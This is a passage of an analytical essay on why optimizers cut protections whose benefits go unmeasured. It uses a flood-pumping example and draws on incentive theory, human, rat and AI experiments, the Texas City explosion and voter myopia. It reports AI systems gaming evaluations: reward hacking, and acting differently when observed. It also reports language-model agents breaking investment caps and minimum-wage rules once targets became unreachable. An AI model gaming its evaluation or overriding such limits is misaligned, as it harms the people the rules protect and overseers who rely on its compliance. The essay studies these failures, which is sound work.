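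Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, generalize this point about bonuses. In their model, a worker divides limited attention among several tasks and finds an hour on one as tiring as an hour on another. Suppose the manager splits her week between finding savings, which show up in the surplus, and having the generators tested, which doesn't. With any bonus on the surplus, moving an hour from testing to savings raises her pay and takes no extra effort, so she spends the whole week on savings. With a fixed salary, she has no reason to prefer either task, so she will divide her time as the owner asks. When the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract of the kind they consider therefore has no bonus, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk.

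This result depends on people willingly doing some work without a bonus. Where they do, it explains how protection can be lost without the budget showing it. The generators can stay in the accounts at $1 million a year while nobody starts them or checks the fuel. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the similar example of factory workers paid by the piece, who may neglect the machines they share.

They also suggest alternatives to weaker bonuses. An employer can forbid the competing activity, or give the measurable tasks to one person on a bonus and the unmeasurable ones to another on a salary. The pumping network, for example, could put its generators under an engineer whose pay does not depend on the surplus. The employer can also make the worker own the equipment, so that the worker bears any loss in its value. This works for a delivery van but less well for flood protection, because no individual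 owner could cover a billion-dollar loss.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the same reasoning to AI systems. They describe a system's behaviour as a mixture of what its evaluation rewards, with weight λ, and what its designers want, with weight 1 − λ. Anything the evaluation omits counts for only 1 − λ times its true value. If the evaluation measures the generators' cost correctly but omits their $5 million benefit, the system values that benefit at $5 million × (1 − λ) and will cut the generators once λ is above 0.8. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing how a system behaves when it is being evaluated and when it is not.

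They present the resulting neglect as an equilibrium that no choice of training method can remove. Their proof supports a narrower claim, because it takes the evaluation as fixed and assumes that the system's behaviour fits their formula. It does not rule out adding the missing item to the evaluation once someone has thought of it. They doubt that designers can keep up, because a system with more tools has more ways for the tools to interact. Ten tools make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, and designers would have to check every pair that matters. The formula also cannot predict which unmeasured protection will be cut first, because it gives every omitted item the same weight, 1 − λ.

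### Tell ignorance from incentive

Knowing why the optimizer would cut a protection helps in choosing how to save it, because a remedy for one cause may not work for another.

| Why the generators go | Effect of supplying the true odds | Effect of charging the full loss after a flood |
|---|---|---|
| The owner learns by trial and error | Helps, if the owner acts on the odds instead of recent years | Little before the first flood |
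| Training clips the loss | None, because the training still rewards the cut | Helps, if the simulation includes enough floods |
| Investors copy the best results | None, unless they change how they choose | Little, because most unprotected networks never pay |
| The company would bear only part of the loss | None | Helps, if the company can pay |

A practical test is to ask what the optimizer would do if it believed the correct odds. A householder who has simply forgotten the last storm might buy shutters. A company with $100 million at stake would agree with the engineer's report and still cut the generators. It would therefore waste money to send that company a better report, or to threaten a well-meaning but badly informed owner with a larger fine.

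Clipping is an incentive problem because it changes what the system is rewarded for, so more data won't fix it. It can be mistaken for a learning problem because it occurs during training and may leave the system with no representation of how bad a flood is. Selection can be mistaken for an incentive problem because the managers who rise to the top may look greedy or reckless when they have never considered the risk. Replacing them with more conscientious people won't help for long if the owner keeps promoting by results.

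Several causes can act together. The company may have too little at stake to want generators, promote whichever manager has the best surplus, and use software that clips large losses. Removing one cause would then have no visible effect, but that wouldn't show the cause was unimportant.

### What goes first

These mechanisms all favour cutting the same sorts of protection. Four questions identify them:

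1. Does it have a visible cost that recurs? A cut saves money in every quiet year only if there is a yearly bill to cut. A concrete wall that the district has already paid for is safer than a generator contract that comes up for renewal.
2. Does it do anything useful on an ordinary day? Suppose the generators could earn money by selling power at busy times. The company with $100 million at stake would keep them if they earned more than $0.5 million a year. A system trained with the $10 million clip would need more than $0.95 million, and a manager competing on results would need the whole $1 million.
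3. Does a rule require it? A requirement that somebody enforces takes the choice away from the optimizer. It protects only what it specifies, so a rule that the network must own generators may leave it with generators that do not start.
4. Who would suffer the harm? The more of it falls on residents, taxpayers or future managers, the less of it counts in the decision.

Applied to the pumping network, the questions give a rough order:

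| Protection | Yearly cost | Everyday benefit | Enforced rule | Who bears most of the harm | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standby generators | $1 million on its own line | None | No | Residents | Cut first |
| Testing the generators | Staff time | None | No | Residents | Lapses without a decision |
| Existing flood wall | Small, for repairs | None | No | Residents | Stays up, with repairs put off |
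| Fire alarms | Small | None | Yes | Staff and company | Kept to the legal minimum |
| Routine pump maintenance | Large | Prevents breakdowns within months | No | Company | Kept |

Pump maintenance may cost more than the generators, and a manager looking for savings would notice it first. Optimizers keep it because neglecting it lowers the surplus within the year. If they turned out to cut maintenance as readily as generators, the explanation would have to be simpler, such as a general dislike of spending.

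The predicted order does not show whether a cut is wise. Some protections with a visible cost and no everyday benefit are useless, and the same pressures would remove them too. The questions do not account for the size of the risk, so an owner still needs to estimate it to know which of the predicted cuts to prevent.

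## Check the prediction against experiments

An experimenter can put a person or an AI system through years of simulated disasters in an hour and calculate the best choice at every step. Experiments can therefore test parts of the prediction that an owner could not test by waiting for real floods. They can show whether decision-makers respond to losses they avoided as well as losses they suffered, whether they forget a danger once they have learned to avoid it, and whether they give up safeguards to meet a target.

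### Storms suffered and storms avoided

Meyer tested his account of trial-and-error learning on 203 students and staff at an American university. Each participant owned a $50,000 house in an imaginary country and lived there through three hurricane seasons of 10 to 14 storms. As a storm approached, they could buy partial protection in steps of $100, up to half protection, or full protection for $2,500. Protection lasted only for that storm. Their score was the value of the house minus damage and spending, and it reset each year. About half the storms came close enough to make protection worthwhile, and full protection was the best choice for 86% of the storms that could do damage.

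In the first year, participants bought full protection in only 33% of the cases where it was warranted, rising to 50% in the third. Their combined spending and losses were 274% above the lowest achievable cost in the first year and 186% above it in the third. They made the opposite mistake much less often, buying protection against harmless storms 14% of the time at first and 10% by the end.

Experience therefore helped, as one would expect when damaging storms arrive several times a season and anyone who buys too little protection soon suffers damage. But experience cannot explain why participants bought so little at the start, before they had lived through any quiet period. Meyer suggests that they may have given more weight to the certain, immediate cost of protection than to damage that was uncertain and still a few seconds away. They also had little money at stake. Besides a $10 fee,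 three participants chosen at random could win up to $50, an average of no more than 74 cents per person.

The evidence for trial and error comes from how participants changed their purchases from one storm to the next. After every storm, a screen showed them the damage they had suffered and the damage they would have suffered without protection. So they could see the counterfactual benefit in dollars, which the owner of the generators never sees. Meyer estimated how each figure affected the next purchase, controlling for the new storm's strength and distance, the participant's worry and their usual level of spending. By his estimates, a $10,000 loss raised the odds of choosing a higher level of protection by between a third and a half. (He also prints one estimate ten times as large, probably by mistake.) The same amount of avoided damage had no detectable effect; its estimated effect was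 at most about a sixth as large, and in the direction of buying less protection.

This result applies to how much protection people bought once they had decided to buy some. Past losses had no detectable effect on whether people bought any. That decision depended mainly on how close the storm came and how worried they were. The owner's choice about the generators is all or nothing, so the experiment supports the prediction less directly than its main result suggests.

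Participants also bought slightly less protection against the next storm after some *near misses*, which are events that could have become catastrophes but did not. This happened when a storm of the greatest strength passed too far away to do much damage. The evidence is weak, since the effect appeared only for the strongest storms, but Meyer cites an earlier experiment with the same result. If an owner shows managers a list of near misses, it may not make them more careful.

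### Protection that lasts

In Meyer's second experiment, 130 new participants could buy protection that lasted longer than one storm. Shutters and roof braces lasted as long as the participant owned the house, while supplies and trimmed trees lasted one season. Each kind could provide half of full protection. Participants lived in three houses for two years each and had to buy protection before they knew whether a storm would form that week. At the prices Meyer set, the best plan was to buy everything immediately and renew the seasonal measures at the start of the second year.

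People learned this better than in the first experiment, where average protection never stayed above 65% even when full protection was the right choice. Here it exceeded 80% by the third house, but participants reached that level slowly, after losses that an earlier purchase would have prevented. When the seasonal measures expired, participants built them up again only as the new season's storms arrived.

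The delay fits the prediction that protection is most likely to be dropped when it has to be paid for repeatedly. But the experiment cannot show that people would have kept the shutters, because the rules did not let them remove any.

The latest loss explained little of the improvement. In Meyer's calculation, a $10,000 loss raised protection the following week by about 0.3 points on a 100-point scale, while each move to a new house raised it by 1.7 points. Participants seem to have learned more from continued play than from the most recent storm.

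Both experiments also started people with no protection, whereas the pumping network already has its generators. Meyer expects that people would keep more protection if they began fully covered and had to accept money to give it up, but he did not test this. Such reluctance might lead a human manager to keep the generators, but it would not help under a training process that tries both options and compares their scores.

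### A gamble that usually pays

Some language models behave as though a rare loss hardly matters, even after they have seen it. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, offered people and language models the same two options 100 times. One always gave 0 points. The other had a 90% chance of gaining 1 point and a 10% chance of losing 10, for an average loss of 0.1 points a round. Nobody told the players the odds, but they saw the results of both options after every round.

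People took the gamble in 71% of rounds. Two models released in 2024, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, took it in 74% to 90%, depending on the model and on how it received the history of earlier rounds. A taste for risk does not explain this. Horowitz and Plonsky also offered the reverse gamble, which was worth taking because it lost 1 point nine times in ten and won 10 points otherwise. People took it in only 28% of rounds, and the models took it in 14% to 49%.

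The first gamble is only slightly unfavourable, so it still has a 45% chance of showing a profit after 100 rounds. A learner that always chose the option with the better average so far would take it in a little under half the rounds. Taking it half the time would therefore be no sign that players neglected the loss, but they took it 71% to 90% of the time.

The models' choices depended mostly on the previous round. Right after losing 10 points, they nearly always avoided the gamble, but one round later they returned to it. A rule of choosing whichever option had yielded more points in the last round matched 81% to 98% of the models' choices in this gamble, compared with 67% of people's. The models did this even when every prompt listed the full history, from which they could have calculated the averages. People were most willing to gamble three rounds after a loss and then became more cautious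 for about ten rounds. Horowitz and Plonsky attribute this to people looking for patterns in the results.

An optimizer that looked only at last year's figures would do without generators after every year without a blackout, no matter how much a flood would cost. The experiment doesn't show that these models would go that far, because the large loss was always 10 points. A billion-dollar loss might have influenced them for longer. Both models were also small and cheap even for 2024, and a stronger model might work out the averages. Anyone planning to let a language model learn from its results can repeat the test on that model in an afternoon.

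### Forgetting a danger after learning to avoid it

The models in that experiment read their results but did not train on them. An agent that does train on its results can learn to avoid a catastrophe and later unlearn this. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) showed this with DQN, DeepMind's Atari system, in a simple game. A player moves left or right on a hill and earns more at each step the higher it stands. If it goes too far right, it falls off and the game ends. DQN soon learned to stop short of the edge, but with further training it began to move right from every position until it fell.

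DQN learns from a store of its recent experience. An agent that avoids the edge adds no new falls to the store, and the old ones eventually drop out. The network then keeps adjusting to examples in which higher ground always earned more reward, with no falls to counter them. This is censoring by protection within a training process. A heavier penalty for falling does not fix this, because the penalty leaves the store with the fall. Keeping every experience would only slow the process, since falls would become a smaller and smaller share of the examples.

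Lipton and colleagues added a second network to estimate the chance that a catastrophe was a few steps away. They permanently stored the positions that came just before earlier catastrophes, and always drew half of the network's training examples from that store. They then reduced the agent's score in proportion to the estimated danger. Agents trained this way stopped falling off the hill within 14 runs. In the Atari game Asteroids, the agents lost fewer lives and scored more, but in Seaquest they scored more while losing lives about as often as before.

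In a game of balancing a pole on a moving cart, agents did badly when the second network detected danger only in the last five steps, because by then they could not save the pole. Lipton and colleagues therefore used a window of 20 steps. They also tried training the ordinary agent more often on its past catastrophes, without the second network, and found no improvement.

This caution reduces reward by a limited amount if good play rarely goes near danger. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best strategy enters the danger zone at most a fraction ε of the time, and the penalty has weight λ. Lipton and colleagues prove that an accurate danger estimate then lowers the best achievable average reward by at most λε. In the hill game, where λ was 40, this guarantee is reassuring only when ε is very small, since an ε of 1% would allow a loss of 0.4 points a step out of a possible 1.

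These experiments used simple games and an old algorithm, and the agents had to encounter some catastrophes before they had any to remember. For the pumps, a simulator could supply the floods. A designer should then check that floods still appear in the training data after the system has learned to prevent them, because they would otherwise disappear at that point.

### Rats that avoided a rare loss

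The clearest evidence against the prediction comes from an experiment with 20 rats. Each rat could poke its nose into any of four holes, and received either sugar pellets or a time-out during which it could not get food. Two holes carried a small risk of a four-minute time-out. Time-outs at the other two never lasted more than 15 seconds, but the common ones were 3 seconds longer than those at the risky holes. The rats had the same kind of choice as the owner of the generators.

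Fewer than 1 in 200 of the rats' choices led to an extreme outcome. Over 41 sessions, 13 of the 20 rats still chose mainly the two protected holes, and about half of those 13 chose them more than 90% of the time. Five others split their choices between a protected hole and an exposed one.

Standard Q-learning, the method on which DQN is based, could not reproduce the rats' behaviour. It estimates the reward from each option and updates the estimate after every result. For 17 of the 20 rats, the best-fitting model gave separate weight to options that could produce an extreme outcome. For the 13 cautious rats, this weighting usually included a penalty on the exposed holes. This penalty does not fade during a quiet period, so it has much the same effect as the weight on imagined losses in the storm shutter game.

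One weakness of the experiment is that the researchers put the protected options at each rat's favourite and second-favourite holes, which they had identified beforehand. A rat that merely kept its old habits would have seemed to be avoiding the four-minute time-out, and its dislike of the other two holes would have looked like a penalty in the model. Habit is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because five rats regularly used the hole they had originally liked least, and on average the rats shifted slightly further towards the protected holes in the ten choices after an extreme time-out.

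Protection also added only 0.6 seconds to the average time-out, leaving out the four-minute ones (9.3 seconds at the protected holes and 8.7 at the exposed ones). About one time-out in ten at the exposed holes lasted 36 seconds. A rat could have learned to avoid those holes from the 36-second time-outs, without remembering the four-minute ones. The pumping network has no such medium-sized floods to serve as a warning.

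The rats had also experienced the danger before they were free to avoid it. During training, the researchers sometimes opened only the exposed holes, and they made sure every rat went through the extreme time-out at least four times.

| | People and hurricanes | Language models and the gamble | Rats and time-outs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the large loss without protection | Several times a season | 1 round in 10 | Under 1 choice in 200 |
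| Smaller losses as a warning | Yes | No | Yes |
| Forced experience of the loss beforehand | No | No | Yes |
| Use of the safe option | 33% of the cases that called for it, rising to 50% | 10% to 26% of rounds | Most choices, for 13 of 20 rats |

The rats faced the rarest loss and did best, so rarity alone doesn't explain the differences between these experiments. Their early experience may have helped them, but the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of the 36-second warnings or the favourite holes. An owner could imitate that experience by putting a system through simulated floods before letting it choose.

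### Reserves and limits under pressure

Two benchmarks from 2026 put language models in charge of simulated businesses and measure whether the models build reserves and respect limits. Neither benchmark trains the models on their results, so neither can show a system learning to cut protection.

Han, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, gave eleven models control of a lending company's finances for 132 simulated months. The company began with $15 million in cash, and a run ended with a score of zero if the cash ran out. Each month the model could bring the accounts up to date, try to raise money or do nothing. New money took between one and six months to arrive, so a model had to raise it before the company needed it.

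Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when the economy turned down. Han and colleagues report that 16% of runs survived all 132 months, although the rates they list for the eleven models average 19%. GPT-5.4 did nothing in 99% of its months and never survived. The most successful model, Qwen3.5-9B, accumulated up to about $100 million in cash and survived 80% of its runs. Two finance professionals who also played raised money early, built even larger reserves and survived.

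The score counted bankruptcy in full, so the models had no incentive to go without a reserve. Each run was a fresh start, so they also had not learned from an uneventful record that reserves were wasteful. They failed to prepare, which is a different weakness from the one that threatens the generators. The professionals probably did better partly because they already knew that good years end.

The other benchmark, EconSafeBench, tests whether models keep to a limit when it conflicts with a target. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Ling, Han and Wang (2026) ran eight models for 30 rounds, raising their targets every ten rounds but keeping the target fixed in matching control runs. When the models managed investments, a rule capped how much they could put into a risky asset. Every model obeyed the cap in the first ten rounds and throughout the control runs. Over the next ten rounds,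 when no permitted trade could reach the target, the models broke the cap in an average of 87.5% of their actions. Over the last ten, they broke it in 84%.

The models behaved differently when they set wages. In the last ten rounds, the target implied a wage of 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum of 2,320. Five of the eight models paid less than the minimum at least some of the time, while GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash never did. Yet GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 had broken the investment cap in at least 90% of their actions after the target first rose. A model that complies with one safeguard under pressure may therefore still violate another.

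Asking a model to misbehave is a poor way to test whether it will. In separate single-decision tests, no model broke the investment cap when a user explicitly asked it to. When the models had a return target and no such request, two of them broke the cap more than 90% of the time.

Like the generators, the investment cap has a benefit that does not count towards the target. These results support the prediction that a written rule will not preserve a protection when keeping it means missing the target. But Ling and colleagues deliberately set targets that the models could not meet within the rules, and an ordinary instruction to increase the surplus does not force a choice between the rules and the target. Before setting a surplus target for the pumping network, the owner should check that the system can reach it while still paying $1 million a year for the generators. Violations may not rise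 gradually enough to give a warning later, since seven of the eight models went from full compliance with the cap to breaking it in 90% to 100% of their actions as soon as the target became unreachable within it.

### A direct test

None of these experiments trained an AI system on its yearly surplus and let it decide whether to keep paying for protection. An engineer could run this experiment with a simulated pumping network. The simplest way is to train two copies of the same system, with the loss from any one flood capped at $100 million for the first copy and $300 million for the second. The generators are worth their cost to a system only if its cap is above $200 million, so the first copy should learn to cut them and the second to keep them.

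The training would have to include many floods and use a method that doesn't rescale rewards. If both copies still cut the generators, the cause would have to be something other than the limit on losses. If both kept them, the system might be relying on what it already knew about floods, especially if it were a language model. The engineer could check by giving the generators a neutral name, such as "service B", and running the test again. The engineer could also train a third copy, with its losses limited to $300 million and several forced floods at the start, to see whether early experience like the rats' makes a system learn sooner to keep its protection.

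## Check the prediction against institutions

Nobody assigns institutions their incentives at random, so a cut to prevention that fits the prediction may still have another cause, such as falling profits. To use a case as evidence, we need to know what the institution rewarded, what it cut and what else could explain the cut. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, investigators published its bonus formula, budgets and internal warnings, so all three are on the public record.

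### Injuries and explosions at Texas City

On March 23, 2005, operators at the refinery were restarting a unit that raises the octane of petrol. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) found that the liquid in a distillation tower had risen to 158 feet, against a normal level of six and a half, while a faulty instrument showed it below nine feet and falling. Flammable liquid shot out of a stack open to the air, and an idling pickup truck ignited the vapour. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

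The refinery's bonus scheme gave cost 50% of the weight and safety 10%, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). For 2003 and 2004, the scheme's only safety measure was the rate of recordable injuries, which leaves out deaths. Three workers died at the refinery in 2004, and managers still raised the site's bonuses. Senior managers also had individual contracts that counted deaths, but health, safety and the environment together usually made up less than 20% of the weight in these contracts.

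By 2004 neither scheme counted process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases. Process safety is the refinery's version of the standby generators. A worker who slips on a staircase adds to this month's injury rate, whereas an untested relief valve may do no visible harm for decades. The measures that affected pay and the ones that didn't moved differently:

| Measure | Did it affect pay? | What happened |
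|---|---|---|
| Recordable injuries | Yes | Managers reported the "best ever" rate in July 2004 |
| Process-safety tasks completed | Not after 2003 | Fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004 |
| Leaks and other losses of containment | No | Rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004 |
| Plant reliability | Yes, in managers' contracts | Equipment availability worsened, to 79th of 82 US refineries |

The drop in completed tasks is the best evidence that the score itself mattered. The refinery's process-safety manager said the completion rate had fallen since the company removed it from the bonus formula in 2003. He was describing one refinery, where budgets and leaders were also changing in those years, so this is far from proof. Reliability got worse even though it counted in managers' contracts, so rewarding something did not guarantee that it improved.

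The injury rate also misled people who were trying to judge the danger. BP's executives considered stepping in at Texas City but held back because the injury rate had improved. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), which BP funded and James Baker led, concluded that BP had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign of acceptable process safety, according to a statement reported by CBS News. In Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*, a BP representative says the company believed conditions were improving because injury rates at the refinery had fallen by 70%. Taking the injury rate out of the bonus formula would not have corrected this belief.

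OSHA, the federal workplace regulator, also relied on injury rates. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* quotes an investigator who said that OSHA concentrated on sites where those rates were high. The agency had carried out only one planned process-safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998.

### What the refinery cut

In 2002 an internal BP review blamed the refinery's poor condition on a decade of cuts, most of them under its previous owner, Amoco. Between 1992 and 1999, total maintenance spending fell by 41% and fixed costs by 52%. Capital spending fell by 84% between 1992 and 2000, and capital spending on safety and safe operation fell by 78% between 1992 and 2002.

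Maintenance fell by less than fixed costs as a whole, and safety capital fell by about as much as all capital, although the years differ slightly. These figures don't show that managers singled out protection for cuts. The pattern looks more like a general dislike of spending, which is the simpler explanation that the prediction has to improve on.

The cuts that followed BP's merger with Amoco fit the prediction better. In 1999 BP told its refineries to reduce their fixed costs by 25%. Texas City cut fire drills, safety committee meetings, training courses, its central training organization and some of its inspection staff. It also cut capital spending on safe operation and legal compliance by $33 million, or 45%, in a single year. None of these cuts would have reduced petrol output the following month. But without knowing what else managers considered cutting and kept, we can't tell whether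 they cut these things first.

Cost also discouraged managers from replacing the open stack with a flare, which burns off escaping vapour. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that a flare would have prevented the accident or made it much less severe. This is the closest parallel to the generators, because a flare of this kind costs money and is useful mainly in a serious accident.

The maintenance cuts are harder to reconcile with the prediction that an optimizer would keep routine pump maintenance. Repenning and Sterman's explanation is that cutting improvement work raises output at first, because people have more time for production, but lowers it later as neglected equipment and methods get worse.

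Suppose the crew at the pumping network spends 20% of its hours on upkeep and the rest running the pumps, and that output is the hours spent running the pumps multiplied by the condition of the equipment. If the manager moves everyone to running the pumps, output rises by 25% immediately. If the equipment then deteriorates by 1% a month, output is still 11% higher after a year. It doesn't return to its old level until 22 months have passed, so a manager who changes jobs after 18 months leaves with a good record. After three years, output is 13% lower than it was before the change.

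Texas City had reached the later stage of this process before the explosion. Much of the extra money it spent from 2000 to 2002 went to emergencies. Total maintenance spending rose by 33% in 2003 and 2004, but a large part of the increase paid for breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. Workers found a thinning pipe during one maintenance shutdown, but the refinery restarted the unit without repairing the pipe. The pipe later ruptured and caused a fire that did $30 million of damage. A rising maintenance budget alone therefore does not show that an institution has restored its protection.

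To predict which protections will disappear, an owner should therefore ask both whether each one is useful on an ordinary day and whether neglecting it would do visible harm before the manager's next review or departure. Consultants who surveyed the refinery in late 2004 found that managers could more easily avoid spending on equipment because the consequences might come later, "on someone else's watch".

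### Other explanations for the cuts

Ignorance explains only some of this. A 2002 study commissioned by the site's director counted more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in two years, warned of a major accident and recommended spending an extra $235 million on maintenance. Managers responded with a five-year, $150 million proposal that dealt mostly with infrastructure such as docks and storage tanks, and made no specific request for the process units. In 2004, three BP process-safety engineers, including the manager responsible at Texas City, published an article saying that measures such as days away from work were a poor guide to process safety. A business plan issued eight days before the explosion warned that the refinery was likely to kill someone within 12 to 18 months.

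The owner of the pumping network has an uneventful record, whereas the refinery had leaks, fires and deaths, and its managers still kept cutting spending. Visible warnings do not always lead to repairs when the score leaves those warnings out. Executives in London may have known less than managers in Texas, since one 2004 report to the group's chief executive praised progress on safety without mentioning the refinery's three major accidents. But some of the executives had seen the 2002 study, and late in 2004 they asked for another 25% budget cut. The refinery's head persuaded them to reverse part of the cut, but less than half.

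Financial pressure is a stronger rival explanation. BP's managers complained that the refinery earned 10% of the company's refining profits while using 18% of the capital spent on environmental and safety compliance. It also spent more on maintenance than similar refineries, according to an industry benchmark. A company might cut such a plant's budget under any bonus scheme. But the benchmark was itself a score, and it included no specific measure of process safety. The refinery also made more than $1 billion in profit in 2004, so BP could have afforded more protection.

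The merger is another possible cause. BP broke up Amoco's central safety organization, and Texas City went through an unusual number of reorganizations and leadership changes. The Baker panel found serious process-safety deficiencies at all five of BP's US refineries, but because BP owned them all, this finding cannot separate the effects of the bonuses, the budgets and the merger. One refinery's leader refused to make the full 25% cut in 1999 because he considered it unsafe. Comparing his refinery with Texas City would at least help to isolate the effect of the budget.

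BP disputed that budgets caused the explosion, and its own investigation did not identify earlier spending decisions as a critical factor or an immediate cause, according to Oil & Gas Journal. The immediate cause was an overfilled tower, but the 1999 cuts had reduced the number of control-room operators watching that area from two to one. In 2003, the refinery gave the remaining operator a third unit to run. A hazard review that year recommended a second operator during startups, but the refinery never acted on the recommendation.

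Texas City is good evidence that people can improve a measured kind of safety while an unmeasured kind deteriorates. It is weaker evidence that the bonus formula caused the cuts, because the cuts began years before BP set the bonuses.

### Voters who reward relief

Elected politicians are scored in votes. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters reward a president's party for preparing for disasters or only for paying relief afterwards. They combined county results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with federal spending records and estimates of disaster damage. Their basic model is

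*V* = county effect + year effect + *b*₁*D* + *b*₂*R* + *b*₃*P* + *b*₄*V*₋₁

Here *V* is the share of a county's vote that went to the president's party, and *V*₋₁ is that party's share at the previous election. *D* is damage, *R* is relief spending and *P* is preparedness spending, all over the three years before the election and each entered as the logarithm of one plus the dollars per person. The county effect removes lasting differences between places, such as a hurricane-prone coast, and the year effect removes national swings. The estimates therefore depend on whether a party did unusually well in a county after unusually high spending there.

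In a version of the model that also accounts for earlier preparedness spending, raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points, or one vote for every $27,000. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even at the upper end of its 95% confidence interval, the same increase in preparedness spending would have gained only about 0.1 points.

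Politicians spent accordingly. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. For every dollar of relief, it spent 28 cents on preparedness before the 1988 election and 1 cent before the 2004 election. The 2004 figure rises to 5 cents if it includes firefighting grants that mostly concerned terrorism.

Healy and Malhotra estimated the value of preparedness by comparing how damage changed in counties that had received different amounts of preparedness spending. They estimated that spending 1% more over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. With average damage of $47 billion a cycle, this saved about $49.4 million for $6.7 million spent, or $7.37 per dollar. The savings continue in later cycles, but they are worth less because money could have earned interest and flood defences wear out.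 Assuming 4% interest and 6% depreciation a year, Healy and Malhotra put the total savings at about $15 per dollar.

The standard error of that estimate implies a 95% interval of about $3 to $27, even if the interest and depreciation rates are exactly right. The estimate is also an average over past projects. The next project might save less, because governments may already have built the most useful ones, but even $3 would be a good return.

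They could measure this benefit because disasters of some kind are common. In 95% of the cases they studied, a county had an event that caused at least $50,000 in damage in the three years before an election. Comparing thousands of counties can therefore reveal the savings, but it would reveal much less about rare blackouts on a shared grid.

Healy and Malhotra also found another possible explanation for the voting pattern. Voters rewarded relief only when the government paid it directly to individuals. Relief for the community, such as money for clearing debris, won no detectable votes, even though its results were visible. Voters may therefore ignore preparedness because they aren't paid directly, rather than because they can't see the disasters it prevents. Preparedness payments to individuals could have helped distinguish between the two explanations, but they made up only 0.4% of preparedness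 spending, too little for a reliable estimate.

Voters were no more responsive to preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so crediting the wrong president probably does not explain their weak response. They were no more responsive to larger projects either.

The link from votes to budgets is plausible but less certain. Counties that had supported the president's party received more relief, but their support made no detectable difference to preparedness spending. Officials at FEMA, the federal disaster agency, told Healy and Malhotra that the shift towards relief came partly from criticism of how the government had treated victims of earlier disasters. After 2001, the government also diverted money from preparing for natural disasters because of its new concern with terrorism.

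One programme suggests that publicity could change how voters reward prevention. In the late 1990s, FEMA's Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders in preparing for disasters. In 2000, the change in the Democrats' vote share since the previous election was 1.9% better in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra warn that these counties may have differed in other ways. The next administration cancelled Project Impact on the day of an earthquake near Seattle, where people credited the programme with limiting the damage.

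### What voters tell pollsters

Surveys show much more support for prevention than the election results do. Respondents in a study by Short, Gilens and Mendelberg preferred prevention to relief by 69% to 20%. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between the two. The median respondent who received no extra information gave preparedness 48%, slightly but significantly less than half.

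The two surveys differ on whether most people put prevention first, possibly because choosing a favourite is different from dividing a budget. Both results differ greatly from actual policy. Bechtel and Mannino calculate that from 1985 to 2010 the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness, so preparedness received about 3% of the total.

The polls and the election results can be consistent. Survey respondents answer a question about prevention, whereas voters in a presidential election choose between two candidates on all issues at once. Suppose an elected council runs the pumping network, all 500,000 residents vote, and 69% of them favour prevention. Every resident who receives a relief cheque after a flood knows about it, but fewer may know that the council pays for generators. If one in a hundred of prevention's supporters knows, and one in fifty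 of those would change their vote because of it, the generators are worth 69 votes.

Voters will sometimes pay for prevention when they vote on it directly. In 2006 Californians approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood protection, with 64% in favour. Healy and Malhotra note that the vote came soon after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, and they doubt that such concern lasts. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the flood defences as one of their top two priorities. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their main concern. The two polls used different questions, so the true decline was probably smaller.

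Living through a disaster doesn't seem to have much lasting effect on support for preparedness either. Bechtel and Mannino found no consistent relationship between the two, whether they measured experience by people's own accounts or by county records of damage and injuries. This counts somewhat against a simple theory of trial and error, although a survey taken years later could miss a brief reaction. They also found that more patient respondents were more supportive of preparedness.

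Bechtel and Mannino told a random third of their respondents that better preparation could have cut the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. This raised the average amount given to preparedness only modestly, from about $44 million to $50 million. In a separate question about a dam that would save $20 million in a flood expected once every ten years, cutting the dam's cost from $14 million to $2 million raised average support only slightly, by less than five points on a 100-point scale.

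A politician who wants to protect people from floods can expect voters to approve of the effort in polls but reward it very little at the next election. Telling voters more about the benefits of prevention may raise their approval without changing how they vote.

### Grants that a court restored

The recent history of American disaster grants shows that a protective programme can survive without winning votes. FEMA's Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities programme (BRIC) pays for work done before a disaster to reduce the damage. The federal government ended the programme in April 2025, but a court ruled that December that this was unlawful, and FEMA reopened it under a court order in March 2026.

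BRIC had a visible cost, benefits that nobody can observe directly and little electoral reward, which are the features the prediction associates with an early cut. But the government's stated reasons for ending it were partly political, and the same reasons might have led officials to end a programme with obvious benefits. So we can't conclude from this case that they cut BRIC because its benefits were invisible.

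The case gives clearer evidence that a statute can save a protection. The grants were restored under one, and nobody had to prove first that they had prevented any damage. But the ruling took eleven months, and a flood could have come before it.

The law also required prevention at the Texas City refinery. Since 1992, federal rules had required refineries to study whether their pressure-relief systems were adequate. By 2005, the study for the tower that overflowed was 13 years overdue, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. Nobody enforced the rule before the explosion, whereas BRIC was restored because somebody went to court.

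### Contracts judged by direct patient care

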